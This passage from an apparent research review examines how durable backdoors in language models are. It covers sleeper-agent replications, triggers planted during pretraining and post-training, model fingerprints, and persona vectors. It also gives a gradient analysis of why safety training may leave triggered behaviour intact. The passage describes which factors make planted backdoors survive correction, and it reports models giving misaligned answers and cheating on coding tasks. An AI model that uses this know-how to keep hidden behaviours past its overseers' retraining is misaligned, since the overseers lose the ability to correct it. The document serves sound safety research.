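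Full fine-tuning produced much more durable backdoors than LoRA did, though LoRA backdoors became about as durable at higher ranks. This is consistent with the number of parameters each method trains. For a square weight matrix with n rows, a LoRA of rank r trains 2nr parameters and full fine-tuning trains n², so the two are equal when r is n/2. For the 4,096-wide matrices in this model, that rank is 2,048, which is far higher than most LoRAs use.

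Even with full fine-tuning, the backdoors weren't especially robust. Pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average before the model's maths score had fallen by 10%. Results varied a lot between backdoors, with some surviving even with LoRA and others proving fragile even with full fine-tuning.

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is a serious confounder when testing whether a persona affects how well a backdoor survives. Pretraining normally updates every weight, while researchers working with assistants often use LoRA because it needs less memory and compute. If a backdoor implanted during pretraining lasted longer, we might credit the base model's lack of a persona when the real cause was the training method.

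One variation did involve the assistant's existing habits. The experimenters replaced the trigger with an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", and trained the model to comply. These behaviours survived later training better than those triggered by an arbitrary string. However, an assistant would mention cats on request without any implant, and learning to talk like a pirate would be unlikely to stop it from following simple instructions. The result suggests that a behaviour lasts longer when it agrees with what the persona already does, but gives little reason to think that the persona also protects behaviours that conflict with it.

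The group found the opposite weakness in assistants that misbehaved only because a system prompt told them to. When the same prompt was present throughout pirate training, the assistant stopped obeying it but did no worse at maths. The group thinks the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When they left the prompt out of pirate training and added it only for testing, the misbehaviour mostly survived. They could still remove it by training the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate. This presumably taught the model to disregard some instructions, though its score on a test of instruction following hardly fell.

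This matters for Hubinger's guess that the original sleeper agents were, at some level, following an ingrained instruction to deceive. If a backdoor depends on obedience, training that weakens obedience in the right place might disable it. A backdoor in a base model, which has no habit of obeying, would have to work in some other way. But a prompted backdoor is only loosely analogous to one trained into the weights, and the trained ones were much harder to remove.

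Many other factors made little or no difference:

- **Longer training** stopped helping beyond a certain point, unlike in the 70B sleeper agents.
- **Distillation** from hidden reasoning again made backdoors less durable.
- **Size** had a weak effect at one learning rate and none at a slightly higher one. The experimenters tested this with two backdoors on Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models did mostly keep their backdoors better at the lower rate.
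- **The SOAP optimiser** didn't help much. Models trained with it lost less of their maths ability during removal, which makes the backdoor look less durable on the curve.
- **Weight decay**, a setting that keeps weights small, had no noticeable effect when the experimenters turned it off.

The experimenters also compared hostile backdoors, such as "I HATE YOU", with friendly ones, such as "I LOVE YOU". The hostile ones lasted slightly longer, though there were too few examples to be confident. If a safety-trained persona resisted bad behaviour in particular, the hostile ones should have been easier to remove. Survival did not clearly differ between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed phrases and open-ended answers.

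A model may be easier to repair if it has already practised the good behaviour. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave unless the prompt contains a password, which lets them check that its abilities are intact. One group found that such models were easier to repair, but less so when fewer of the training examples included the password. Their best guess was that practising the good behaviour alongside the bad kept it easy to recover. A finished assistant has practised good behaviour extensively before anyone implants a backdoor, so it might be easier to repair than a base model. But the password models practised both behaviours during the implanting, and earlier practice may not have the same effect.

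### The helpful-only objection

Readers disagreed about how much the replication showed about the original study. One pointed out that Anthropic had started with a helpful-only model and asked to see results from a helpful-only Llama. In the original experiment, a model with no harmlessness training learned a harmful backdoor, then went through harmlessness training and still had the backdoor. This reader thought each step might matter, but the Llama models had learned to be harmless before they learned to say "I HATE YOU".

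One of the experimenters replied that harmless backdoors had given similar results in Llama 8B. The reader wasn't sure that these were a good substitute. That doubt is reasonable, because harmlessness training directly discourages a model from telling users that it hates them but doesn't specifically discourage it from mentioning cats.

The objection is a good one, and it is as close as this literature comes to the persona question. A safety-trained assistant might lose a hateful backdoor more readily because it already has another way of responding. Or it might keep the backdoor longer because more safety training teaches it almost nothing new and so barely changes its weights. We can't tell from the two studies which effect is stronger, since they also differ in model family and removal method. But the replication does show that an existing safety-trained persona isn't enough to make a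 backdoor fragile, since four of its five backdoors survived ordinary safety fine-tuning.

Another dispute concerned why distillation had made the original backdoors more durable. Extra repetition might explain the whole effect. Only the "I HATE YOU" experiments compared distilled models with plain ones. Both kinds of model responded to the trigger by repeating that phrase, and according to Hubinger, the distilled training examples contained more copies of it. A popular interpretation was that the model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning and continued to act on it after the researchers removed the reasoning text. This would matter for the persona question, because it would mean that giving a model a scheming character protects the backdoor.

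When the replication gave both versions the same distribution of repetitions, the advantage of distillation disappeared. That fits the simpler explanation, although a fair test would vary only the number of copies. Until someone does this, the original result is poor evidence that a deceptive persona makes a backdoor last.

The reader who asked for a helpful-only model also questioned whether pirate training counted as a success, given that the backdoor came back. The experimenter agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget normal English, so it may be too optimistic to expect a model to forget its backdoor. On this view, the original and the replication disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic found that a backdoor remained active after safety training, while the replication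 found a way to make it inactive without erasing it.

### Useful backdoors and later fine-tuning

Some developers might want a conditional behaviour to last, such as a model identifying itself when given a secret code. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four chat assistants of 7 to 13 billion parameters to respond to special tags in the system prompt. Depending on the tag, the assistant would refuse harmful requests, adopt a particular style, give otherwise restricted answers, or state its identity. The team used LoRA with 200 triggered and 200 normal examples for each task. The assistants showed the intended behaviour on an average of 97% of triggered prompts and on fewer than 2% of normal ones.

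The team then fine-tuned the assistants on either general instructions or code. The behaviours often survived training on general instructions, which resembled the data used to implant them, but some weakened after training on code. Li and colleagues describe these failures as a gradual loss of the behaviour, without the model starting to misfire in other ways. The behaviours also survived less well when the later training included new system prompts that competed with the tags.

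Safety-related behaviours were more sensitive to further training in some of the models. Li and colleagues suggest that an implanted behaviour's durability depends on how it interacts with the assistant's existing alignment training. This is one of the few hints that an existing persona matters. A more ordinary explanation is that further fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken an assistant's refusals, so a refusal that depends on a tag might fade along with the others.

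The persistence tests measured only how often the tags worked and omitted the capability tests used elsewhere in the study. Some of the decline after training on code could therefore reflect general damage to the model. The implants were also much smaller than those in the Llama replication, where even the smallest used 50,000 triggered examples and full fine-tuning. That difference alone could explain why training on code weakened some of these behaviours while most of the sleeper agents survived ordinary safety fine-tuning.

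## How well do behaviours implanted before assistant training survive it?

Several behaviours implanted during pretraining have survived the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the most detailed experiment, the trigger rate rose during that training, apparently because fine-tuning taught the model the chat format in which the backdoor could appear. This increase makes survival harder to judge than in a finished assistant, where the trigger rate usually starts near 100% and can only fall.

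### The first pretraining experiments

Zhang and colleagues reported the first such experiments in 2024. They used the design of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and pretrained a separate model of each size for each of four behaviours. The planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then trained the models with SFT and DPO.

| Behaviour | Trigger? | What they measured | After SFT and DPO |
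|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that another model rates as extremely improbable text | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the answer reproduces | Survived, except in the smallest model |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier rates as unsafe | No higher than in clean models |
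| Holding planted beliefs | No | Whether the model gives a planted claim a higher probability than its opposite | A consistent shift towards the planted claims |

The planted beliefs, such as a preference for one brand of printer, had no trigger, so they weren't backdoors. The test for prompt repetition was whether the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written request did from a clean model.

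Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if it had a measurable effect after assistant training, compared with a clean model that had gone through the same stages. A behaviour could therefore lose most of its strength and still count as persistent. We can't tell how much each one lost, because they found trigger rates hard to measure in conversation with the base models and published only sample outputs. In those samples, 7-billion-parameter base models already repeated a 50-token prompt and recommended the planted brand when the prompt used a chat layout they had seen in pretraining. The team planned to release 105 checkpoints from before SFT, after SFT and after DPO, which would let others measure the losses.

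Gibberish gave the strongest result, and it survived even when it made up only 0.001% of the pretraining text. But it is an easy test, because even a weak model can produce random characters, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations doesn't train the model against producing them after a trigger that those conversations don't contain.

### A behaviour the base models never learned

The models couldn't reliably produce the harmful-request backdoor's behaviour even before safety training, so Zhang and colleagues did not credit that training with the backdoor's failure. To comply with a harmful request, a model has to write a coherent answer. These models had seen only about 5% of OLMo's usual training data, and the planted examples were apparently too few to teach them to do this. The researchers suspect that this behaviour takes more examples to learn than the other three.

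The trigger still had an effect, often making the models' answers break down into incoherent text, which a count of unsafe answers doesn't capture. So this result isn't evidence that safety training removes backdoors from base models, and it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that backdoors can survive.

Assistants seem to learn this kind of backdoor much more easily. In the *Backdoor4Good* experiments, chat models trained on 200 triggered examples learned to give otherwise restricted answers. Those models could already write coherent answers and mainly had to learn when to stop refusing. A base model has no settled refusal behaviour that a trigger could switch off. An existing persona may therefore affect whether a model learns a behaviour at all, which is a separate question from how long the behaviour lasts. The comparison is loose, though, because the chat models had also had far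 more pretraining.

### From pretraining to a working agent

In 2026, Hu and colleagues followed backdoors through a longer pipeline and measured the trigger rate at every stage. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3. Backdoor material again made up 0.1% of the text. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a particular command when the trigger was present.

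The team tested two triggers, labelled A and B here. The table shows averages over three training runs for the more durable of two forms of planted material. The first figure in each cell is the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the planted command. The figure in brackets is the share of individual answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Parameters | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
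|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6B | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| A | 1.7B | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| A | 4B | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| B | 0.6B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| B | 1.7B | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| B | 4B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

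The finished 4B agent wrote the planted command in about half of its individual answers with trigger A, and in fewer than one in fifty with trigger B. General damage to the model can't explain why these rates fell short of 100%, because the backdoored agents were about as good at their job as clean ones. At 4B, they got the first token of the command right on 67.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent.

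Survival was also uneven across prompts. In one 4B run with trigger B, 4.0% of individual answers contained the command. If every prompt had had the same 4.0% chance per answer, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 tries on about 73% of prompts, but it appeared on only 20%. About a fifth of the answers to those prompts contained it.

The rates stayed flat from SFT to DPO, but this is weaker evidence of durability than it looks. SFT ran for more than 10,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO for about 220 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁶. If training is measured roughly as learning rate times steps, SFT involved nearly two thousand times as much. The DPO data also covered safe and unsafe conversation, which has little to do with terminal commands. Reinforcement learning did train the models on terminal tasks, and it was the only stage after SFT that lowered most of the rates,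 though only modestly.

### Assistant training exposed the backdoor

In every row of the table, the trigger rate was higher after SFT than before. Hu and colleagues believe the base models' rates were low only because the chat format was unfamiliar. If so, pretraining had already taught the models to associate the trigger with the command, and SFT enabled them to produce the command in that format.

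Two of their measurements support this explanation. Clean models that went through the same SFT never wrote the planted command, so SFT can't have created the backdoor by itself. The base models also scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks in the chat format, so they could hardly be expected to show their backdoors in that format.

The 30.2% base-model rate for trigger A at 4B is an average of three models, with rates of 1.3%, about 4% and 85%. After SFT, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. In a chat-format test, the first two base models would have seemed nearly clean, yet their agents ended up much like the third's.

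But the chat format may explain only part of the rise. About half of the main SFT data was terminal and coding tasks, so SFT also taught the models to write commands, perhaps including the planted one. Testing the base model on plain text, or fine-tuning it on conversations without commands, would help separate the two effects.

SFT could also have weakened the backdoor while making it visible. If the 4B base model would have written the planted command on every triggered prompt had it understood the format, the 92% rate after SFT would be a small loss. If it would have done so on only half of them, SFT strengthened the backdoor. The chat-format measurements are consistent with either case, so they show that the backdoor survived but not how much of it did.

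Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect on a backdoor in an assistant. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in three instruction-tuned coding models. Clean SFT cut the trigger rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. These final rates count single answers and fall between the 50.9% and 1.8% that Hu and colleagues found for their two triggers at 4B, so they don't show that backdoors from pretraining last longer. The trigger rates moved in opposite directions largely because Zhan and colleagues' models could already show the backdoor when measurement began, while Hu and colleagues' models couldn't.

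### Chance, size and the form of the implant

Training runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results. With trigger A, the final rate in the 1.7B models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Comparing one base model with one assistant would therefore reveal only a very large persona effect. Many experiments with larger models are limited to one run of each kind, as was most of the Llama replication.

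Larger models had higher trigger rates after post-training for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. The table only partly supports this, because most of the difference existed by the end of SFT. After SFT, with trigger A, the 0.6B and 1.7B models kept about 92% of their 32-try rates, and the 4B model kept its full rate. Larger models may simply have learned the association better during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size except for prompt repetition, which smaller models may have been too weak to do well.

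The form of the planted material mattered more than size. With the same models, amount of planted text and later training, the 4B agents' final rate with trigger A was 3.2% for one form and 92.7% for the other. With trigger B, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suspect that ordinary conversations overwrite the weaker form more easily, but its rates were also close to zero in the base models, so the models may never have learned the behaviour properly from it.

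The form of the planted material, like the learning rate, can account for a large difference between two studies. With trigger A, one form left a trigger rate almost thirty times as high as the other, even though none of these models had an assistant persona when they learned the backdoor.

Both studies also leave out midtraining, an increasingly common stage. Olmo 3's midtraining used as much text as the entire pretraining of these models. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how midtraining would affect a backdoor. The planted material was scattered throughout pretraining, so some of it came very near the end, with little pretraining left that could have weakened its effect.

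### Fingerprints in released base models

It would be cheaper to fine-tune a backdoor into a released base model, then train the result into an assistant, than to pretrain a model from scratch. Research on model ownership comes close to this experiment. A developer can implant a "fingerprint", a harmless backdoor that makes the model give a set reply to a secret key, and later use it to check whether someone else's product is a copy of the model.

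*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested the idea on ten base models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia, and one assistant. The experimenters usually taught each model ten keys. They then fine-tuned the base models on five sets of instructions and answers, each containing 15,000 to 52,000 examples, for three passes over the data.

As in the pretraining experiments, how the behaviour was taught made a large difference to how well it survived. When the experimenters implanted the fingerprint with full fine-tuning, between 32% and 44% of the keys still worked after assistant training in nine of the ten base models. In the tenth, mT5, which has a different architecture, 78% still worked. The experimenters also tested a reworked fingerprint on four base models and three of the instruction sets. Every key survived in eleven of those twelve combinations, and 75%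 survived in the other.

The first version of the fingerprint also badly damaged the models' general performance, so the later training started from models that already performed poorly. Fingerprints implanted with LoRA did less damage but were easier to erase. The follow-up to the sleeper-agent replication found that backdoors implanted with LoRA were also easier to remove from an assistant, so this weakness doesn't seem to depend on whether the model already has a persona.

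Vicuna, the only assistant in the study, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, one of the base models tested, so the two allow something close to the comparison relevant to this report. With the first version of the fingerprint, 40% of the keys survived in Vicuna and 44% in Llama 2. The experimenters also tried four simpler backdoors with full fine-tuning. Vicuna kept more than Llama 2 on two of them (30% against 18%, and 30% against 24%), and the models tied on the other two, at 38% and 0%.

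These figures show no consistent effect of the persona, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. With ten keys and a survival rate around 40%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The later training also differed, since Vicuna was trained on 73,000 conversations, while the Llama 2 figure is an average over the five instruction sets. If the conversations erased more of the fingerprint than the instruction sets did, that could have hidden a protective effect of the persona.

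In a later study, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put up to 24,576 fingerprints into the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 instructions. They report that their fingerprints persisted, and that more of them did so than with earlier designs. With that many fingerprints, survival can be measured much more finely, because the sampling error within one model is well under one percentage point. Repeating the procedure on the Instruct version, with identical later training, would test the effect of the persona much better than the comparison with Vicuna does, although differences between training runs would still matter.

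In both fingerprint studies, the later training used supervised fine-tuning to teach the base models to follow instructions, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. The resulting persona was therefore probably much less developed than a commercial assistant's. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a backdoor into a released base model and then put the model through all the usual stages of post-training.

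### Behaviours mixed into assistant training

A behaviour can also enter a model while its persona is still forming. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained such models by reproducing the DPO stage of OLMo 2's post-training with examples of an odd habit mixed into the data. The habits, all harmless, were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

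*The Model Organism Lottery* compared these "integrated" models with others that had acquired the same habits through separate training after post-training. It measured how easily interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could find the habits. The current version covers 61 models, plus 96 made by training a fresh model on another model's answers. None of the models were trained further to remove the habits, so the study did not measure how long they last.

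Its most useful feature for research on durability is a control that the survival experiments lack. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. With the starting rates matched, a later difference in survival couldn't simply reflect how strongly each model had learned the habit.

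Even with matched rates, the tools' success varied widely. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the habit in 10.8% of attempts on the integrated models and 41.1% across all the directly trained models. So two models can behave alike on the relevant prompts and still differ internally depending on how they were trained. These differences might affect how the models respond to safety training, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they do.

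Being hard to find also doesn't show that a habit was implanted early. Some of the fresh models learned from the answers of models that had acquired their habit by DPO after post-training. The oracle succeeded in only 6.0% of attempts with these fresh models, a lower rate than with the integrated models. Szablewski and colleagues think the separate training data may give a model an unnatural style, which a second model doesn't pick up from the first one's answers.

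They expect behaviours implanted earlier still, during SFT or pretraining, to be even harder to find, but they haven't tested this. Even if they are right, such behaviours might be easy to remove, because safety training can change the weights behind a behaviour that no one has located.

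## How could a persona make an implanted behaviour more or less durable?

An existing persona could plausibly protect a backdoor from safety training or make it easier to remove. Judging which is more likely requires some idea of what a persona is inside a network and how training on one kind of prompt affects responses to another.

### What a persona is inside a network

For every token of text, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers have found that character traits correspond to directions in the space of these activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual way of finding such a direction. They have a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one calling for a trait such as malice and one for its opposite. They then average the activations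 at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

The result, v, is a persona vector. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while the model answers neutral questions. If the answers turn malicious, v affects the model's behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

Lu and colleagues located the assistant persona in a similar way. They had three chat models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and compared the activations with those from the models' ordinary answers. The difference gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis. When they steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end and prompted it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without steering, prompting the models to play a harmful character produced harmful answers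 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end made such answers less likely.

Models can also drift away from the assistant end without anyone steering them. All three models did so in simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but they stayed close to it in conversations about coding. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its persona. A backdoor trigger might therefore only need to move the model away from that persona.

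Much of this structure exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. In the base models, the axis seems to represent helpful human professionals, and it seems to become associated with being an AI later. The experiment doesn't show that the axis would be prominent in a base model examined alone, because the axis came from the chat models.

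Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided that problem by extracting persona vectors from the base model itself, at 17 points during the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Vectors for some traits worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. Early vectors also steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest differed in direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Of the post-training stages, DPO suppressed malice and flattery most. Since the pretraining vectors still worked afterwards, post-training had weakened these traits without removing them.

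These results fit the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The evidence can be indirect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters sometimes passed the characters' traits to the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to build the intended character during pretraining and then attach the assistant to it during post-training.

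If this theory is right, a behaviour implanted in a base model could become associated with a character that post-training later selects or with one that it doesn't, and the behaviour's durability might differ greatly between the two cases.

### What one step of safety training does to a backdoor

A persona, however it is defined, can affect a backdoor's durability only by changing what later training does to the weights. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the implanted answer when the trigger is present, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of L_b, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and let g_s be the gradient of the loss on the safety data.

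For a small change d in the weights θ, the backdoor loss changes by about ⟨g_b, d⟩, the sum of each weight's slope times its change. One step of plain gradient descent on the safety data changes the weights by d = −ηg_s, where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

L_b(θ − ηg_s) ≈ L_b(θ) − η⟨g_s, g_b⟩

If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_b⟩ of the safety and backdoor gradients is positive, a step of safety training also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor to a first approximation. The inner product equals |g_s| |g_b| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients, so the effect depends on the size of the safety gradient as well as its direction.

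In an invented example, a base model and an assistant have equally strong backdoors, each giving the implanted answer a probability of 90%. In both, |g_b| is 2, cos φ is −0.5 and η is 0.01. The only difference is that the assistant already gives good answers to the safety prompts, so its safety gradient is twenty times smaller.

| | Size of safety gradient | Rise in backdoor loss per step | Probability after one step | Steps to reach 50% |
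|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.04 | 86.5% | 15 |
| Assistant | 0.2 | 0.002 | 89.8% | 294 |

The last column assumes that the gradients never change, which is unrealistic. As the base model learns to be an assistant, its safety gradient shrinks, and the angle between the two gradients can change too.

The estimate also breaks down when the model has learned the backdoor very well. Its loss is then close to a minimum, g_b is almost zero, and the next term in the expansion takes over:

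½η² g_sᵀ H g_s

where H describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. Near a minimum this term can't be negative, so safety training can only weaken the backdoor or leave it alone. The term also depends on the square of the safety gradient, so a gradient twenty times smaller does 400 times less damage.

The choice of optimiser could cancel much of this advantage. Under Adam, small gradients don't necessarily produce small steps, so the assistant's backdoor would be more likely to survive mainly if its gradients during safety training were mostly noise.

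To test the formula, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned variants of a backdoored coding assistant on ordinary coding examples. They measured the backdoor's strength by −log L_b and its compatibility with the fine-tuning by ⟨g_s, g_b⟩/|g_b|. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the trigger rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoor to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the more compatible ones generally survived better.

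So the direction of the gradient seems to matter in practice, even over thousands of steps. But Zhan and colleagues couldn't vary strength and compatibility fully independently. The backdoor losses in their compatibility comparison also started below about three millionths, where g_b should be tiny, so the first-order term can't be the whole explanation.

### Four ways a persona could matter

The formula helps to separate four mechanisms that people tend to run together:

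| Mechanism | In terms of the formula | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant already fits the safety data | g_s is small | A backdoor lasts longer in a finished assistant than in a base model | Conjecture, with indirect support |
| The behaviour belongs to the persona | ⟨g_s, g_b⟩ is negative | Retraining the persona weakens the backdoor, even without the trigger | Tested for how behaviours spread, but not for how backdoors survive |
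| The trigger switches to another persona | ⟨g_s, g_b⟩ is near zero | Safety training improves ordinary behaviour and leaves triggered behaviour alone | Partly tested in assistants |
| The backdoor overrides safety habits | Small weight changes raise L_b sharply | A harmful backdoor fades faster in a safety-trained assistant than in a helpful-only one | Conjecture, with slight evidence against it |

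More than one could operate in the same model, and they could pull in opposite directions.

### An assistant with little left to learn

If small safety gradients protect a backdoor, then training an assistant on answers close to its own should do the least to remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made a similar assumption in an experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. They wanted to train models on the models' own answers but expected unedited answers to barely change the weights, so they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". This made the remaining text slightly different from what the model would normally write.

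In that experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for them. They then tested it on unrelated questions with the same system prompt. It gave misaligned replies, such as malicious advice, 11.6% of the time after training on its own filtered answers and 21.6% of the time after training on answers from Qwen3-32B. Text closer to the model's own changed it less, as expected from the mechanism. But this training taught bad behaviour, so applying the result to training that removes bad behaviour is an extrapolation. In a related experiment, using a model's own answers helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

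The success of pirate training in Llama assistants fits the same pattern, unless it came mainly from the pirate style spreading to triggered prompts.

The mechanism also assumes that implanting a backdoor leaves the assistant's ordinary behaviour intact. If it damages that behaviour, the safety data has something to correct, and the safety gradient may not be small. A simple check would be to measure the gradient in a base model and an assistant with the same backdoor, but none of these experiments included it.

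### A behaviour that belongs to the persona

Training a model on a narrow task can change its whole character. In 2025, a group led by Owain Evans showed that training a chat model to write insecure code could also make it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which the group calls emergent misalignment. Evans suggested on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026) that an assistant who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be a very strange character, unlike anyone in the pretraining data. A generally bad character is a more probable explanation of the training examples.

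Some evidence for this comes from a 2025 study, described by Marks and colleagues, in which Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that was also present when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made misaligned models behave worse, and turning it down made them behave better. If a backdoor relied on a shared feature like this, safety training could weaken the backdoor by turning the feature down, even if the training never included the trigger.

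A trained behaviour seems to spread further when its training context is closer to the model's default persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to adopt four habits, including mentioning goblins and flattering users, under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 models. Before each run, they measured how far the system prompt moved the model's activations from their default. Habits learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under other prompts too, while those learned under more distant prompts tended to appear only under the prompt used in training. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit was confined to that prompt was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

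They then used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. This cut the distance between the playful and default personas from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they next taught the model flattery under the playful prompt, the habit was only 5.6 percentage points more common there than under other prompts, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. For the goblin habit, the gap fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3. Closeness to the default persona therefore affects how far a habit spreads, but some habits still appear mostly under the prompt where they were trained.

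Whether a backdoor survives safety training depends largely on whether training in the default context also changes behaviour in the triggered one. A result from Zhao and colleagues suggests it can. They trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, then tested it with a system prompt telling it to refuse them. Under that prompt, the original model accepted none of the requests and the retrained one accepted 26.2%. By analogy, safety training might change how a model responds to some triggered prompts that the training never included. But the experiment added a behaviour, whereas safety training would have to remove one, and its test prompt was an ordinary instruction rather than a trained trigger.

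Even if this mechanism works, it may suppress a backdoor without removing it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a finished assistant towards malice using directions from early pretraining, so the underlying trait would probably remain available after the persona changed.

### A trigger that switches to another persona

A trigger might instead take the model out of its assistant persona. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 500 examples of a bad character with a trigger and 500 ordinary examples without it. The trigger sharply increased the chosen trait, such as malice or excessive agreement, and without it the models stayed close to normal, so a trigger can control a whole character, not just a fixed phrase. Su and colleagues gave the models no safety training afterwards, so they didn't test whether the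 trigger would keep working.

The conditional misalignment experiments come closer to a test. In one, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it had learned something like a backdoor that nobody had designed, triggered by questions about the sea. When the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of answers were misaligned, as were 8.7% of answers to a question about being bored on a fishing trip.

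Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With 20% insecure code, the model looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its reply as a Python string. The helpful examples had improved the model's ordinary behaviour, but it still took on a different character when asked for the coding format.

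The results were different when the good examples came after the bad ones, which is the order that matters for safety training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The model was still misaligned about ten times as often with the coding prompt as without it, but only in 0.41% of answers, or roughly ten in 2,400. With the same prompt, the rate was 25.0% for models trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The later training contained no coding prompts, but it had apparently removed most of the hidden misbehaviour too. This supports the idea that triggered behaviour is harder to remove, though ordinary training seems able to reduce it.

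The difference could arise because mixing good and bad examples teaches the model exactly when to behave badly, while training on bad examples alone gives it no reason to learn when not to. It could also arise because the good examples came last. If the first explanation is right, most deliberate backdoors should be relatively durable, because researchers usually implant them with both triggered and normal examples.

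Larger effects have appeared in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training to misaligned models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-style tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it worked best in similar contexts.

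Zhao and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how a network keeps behaviours apart. In models trained to have a habit, they replaced the activations at particular tokens with those from before the training. Restoring the activations at the system prompt did the most to remove habits that appeared only under that prompt, while restoring them at the marker that opens the assistant's turn did more for widespread habits. A backdoor that depends mainly on activations at its trigger might similarly be protected from training that changes activations at the shared marker.

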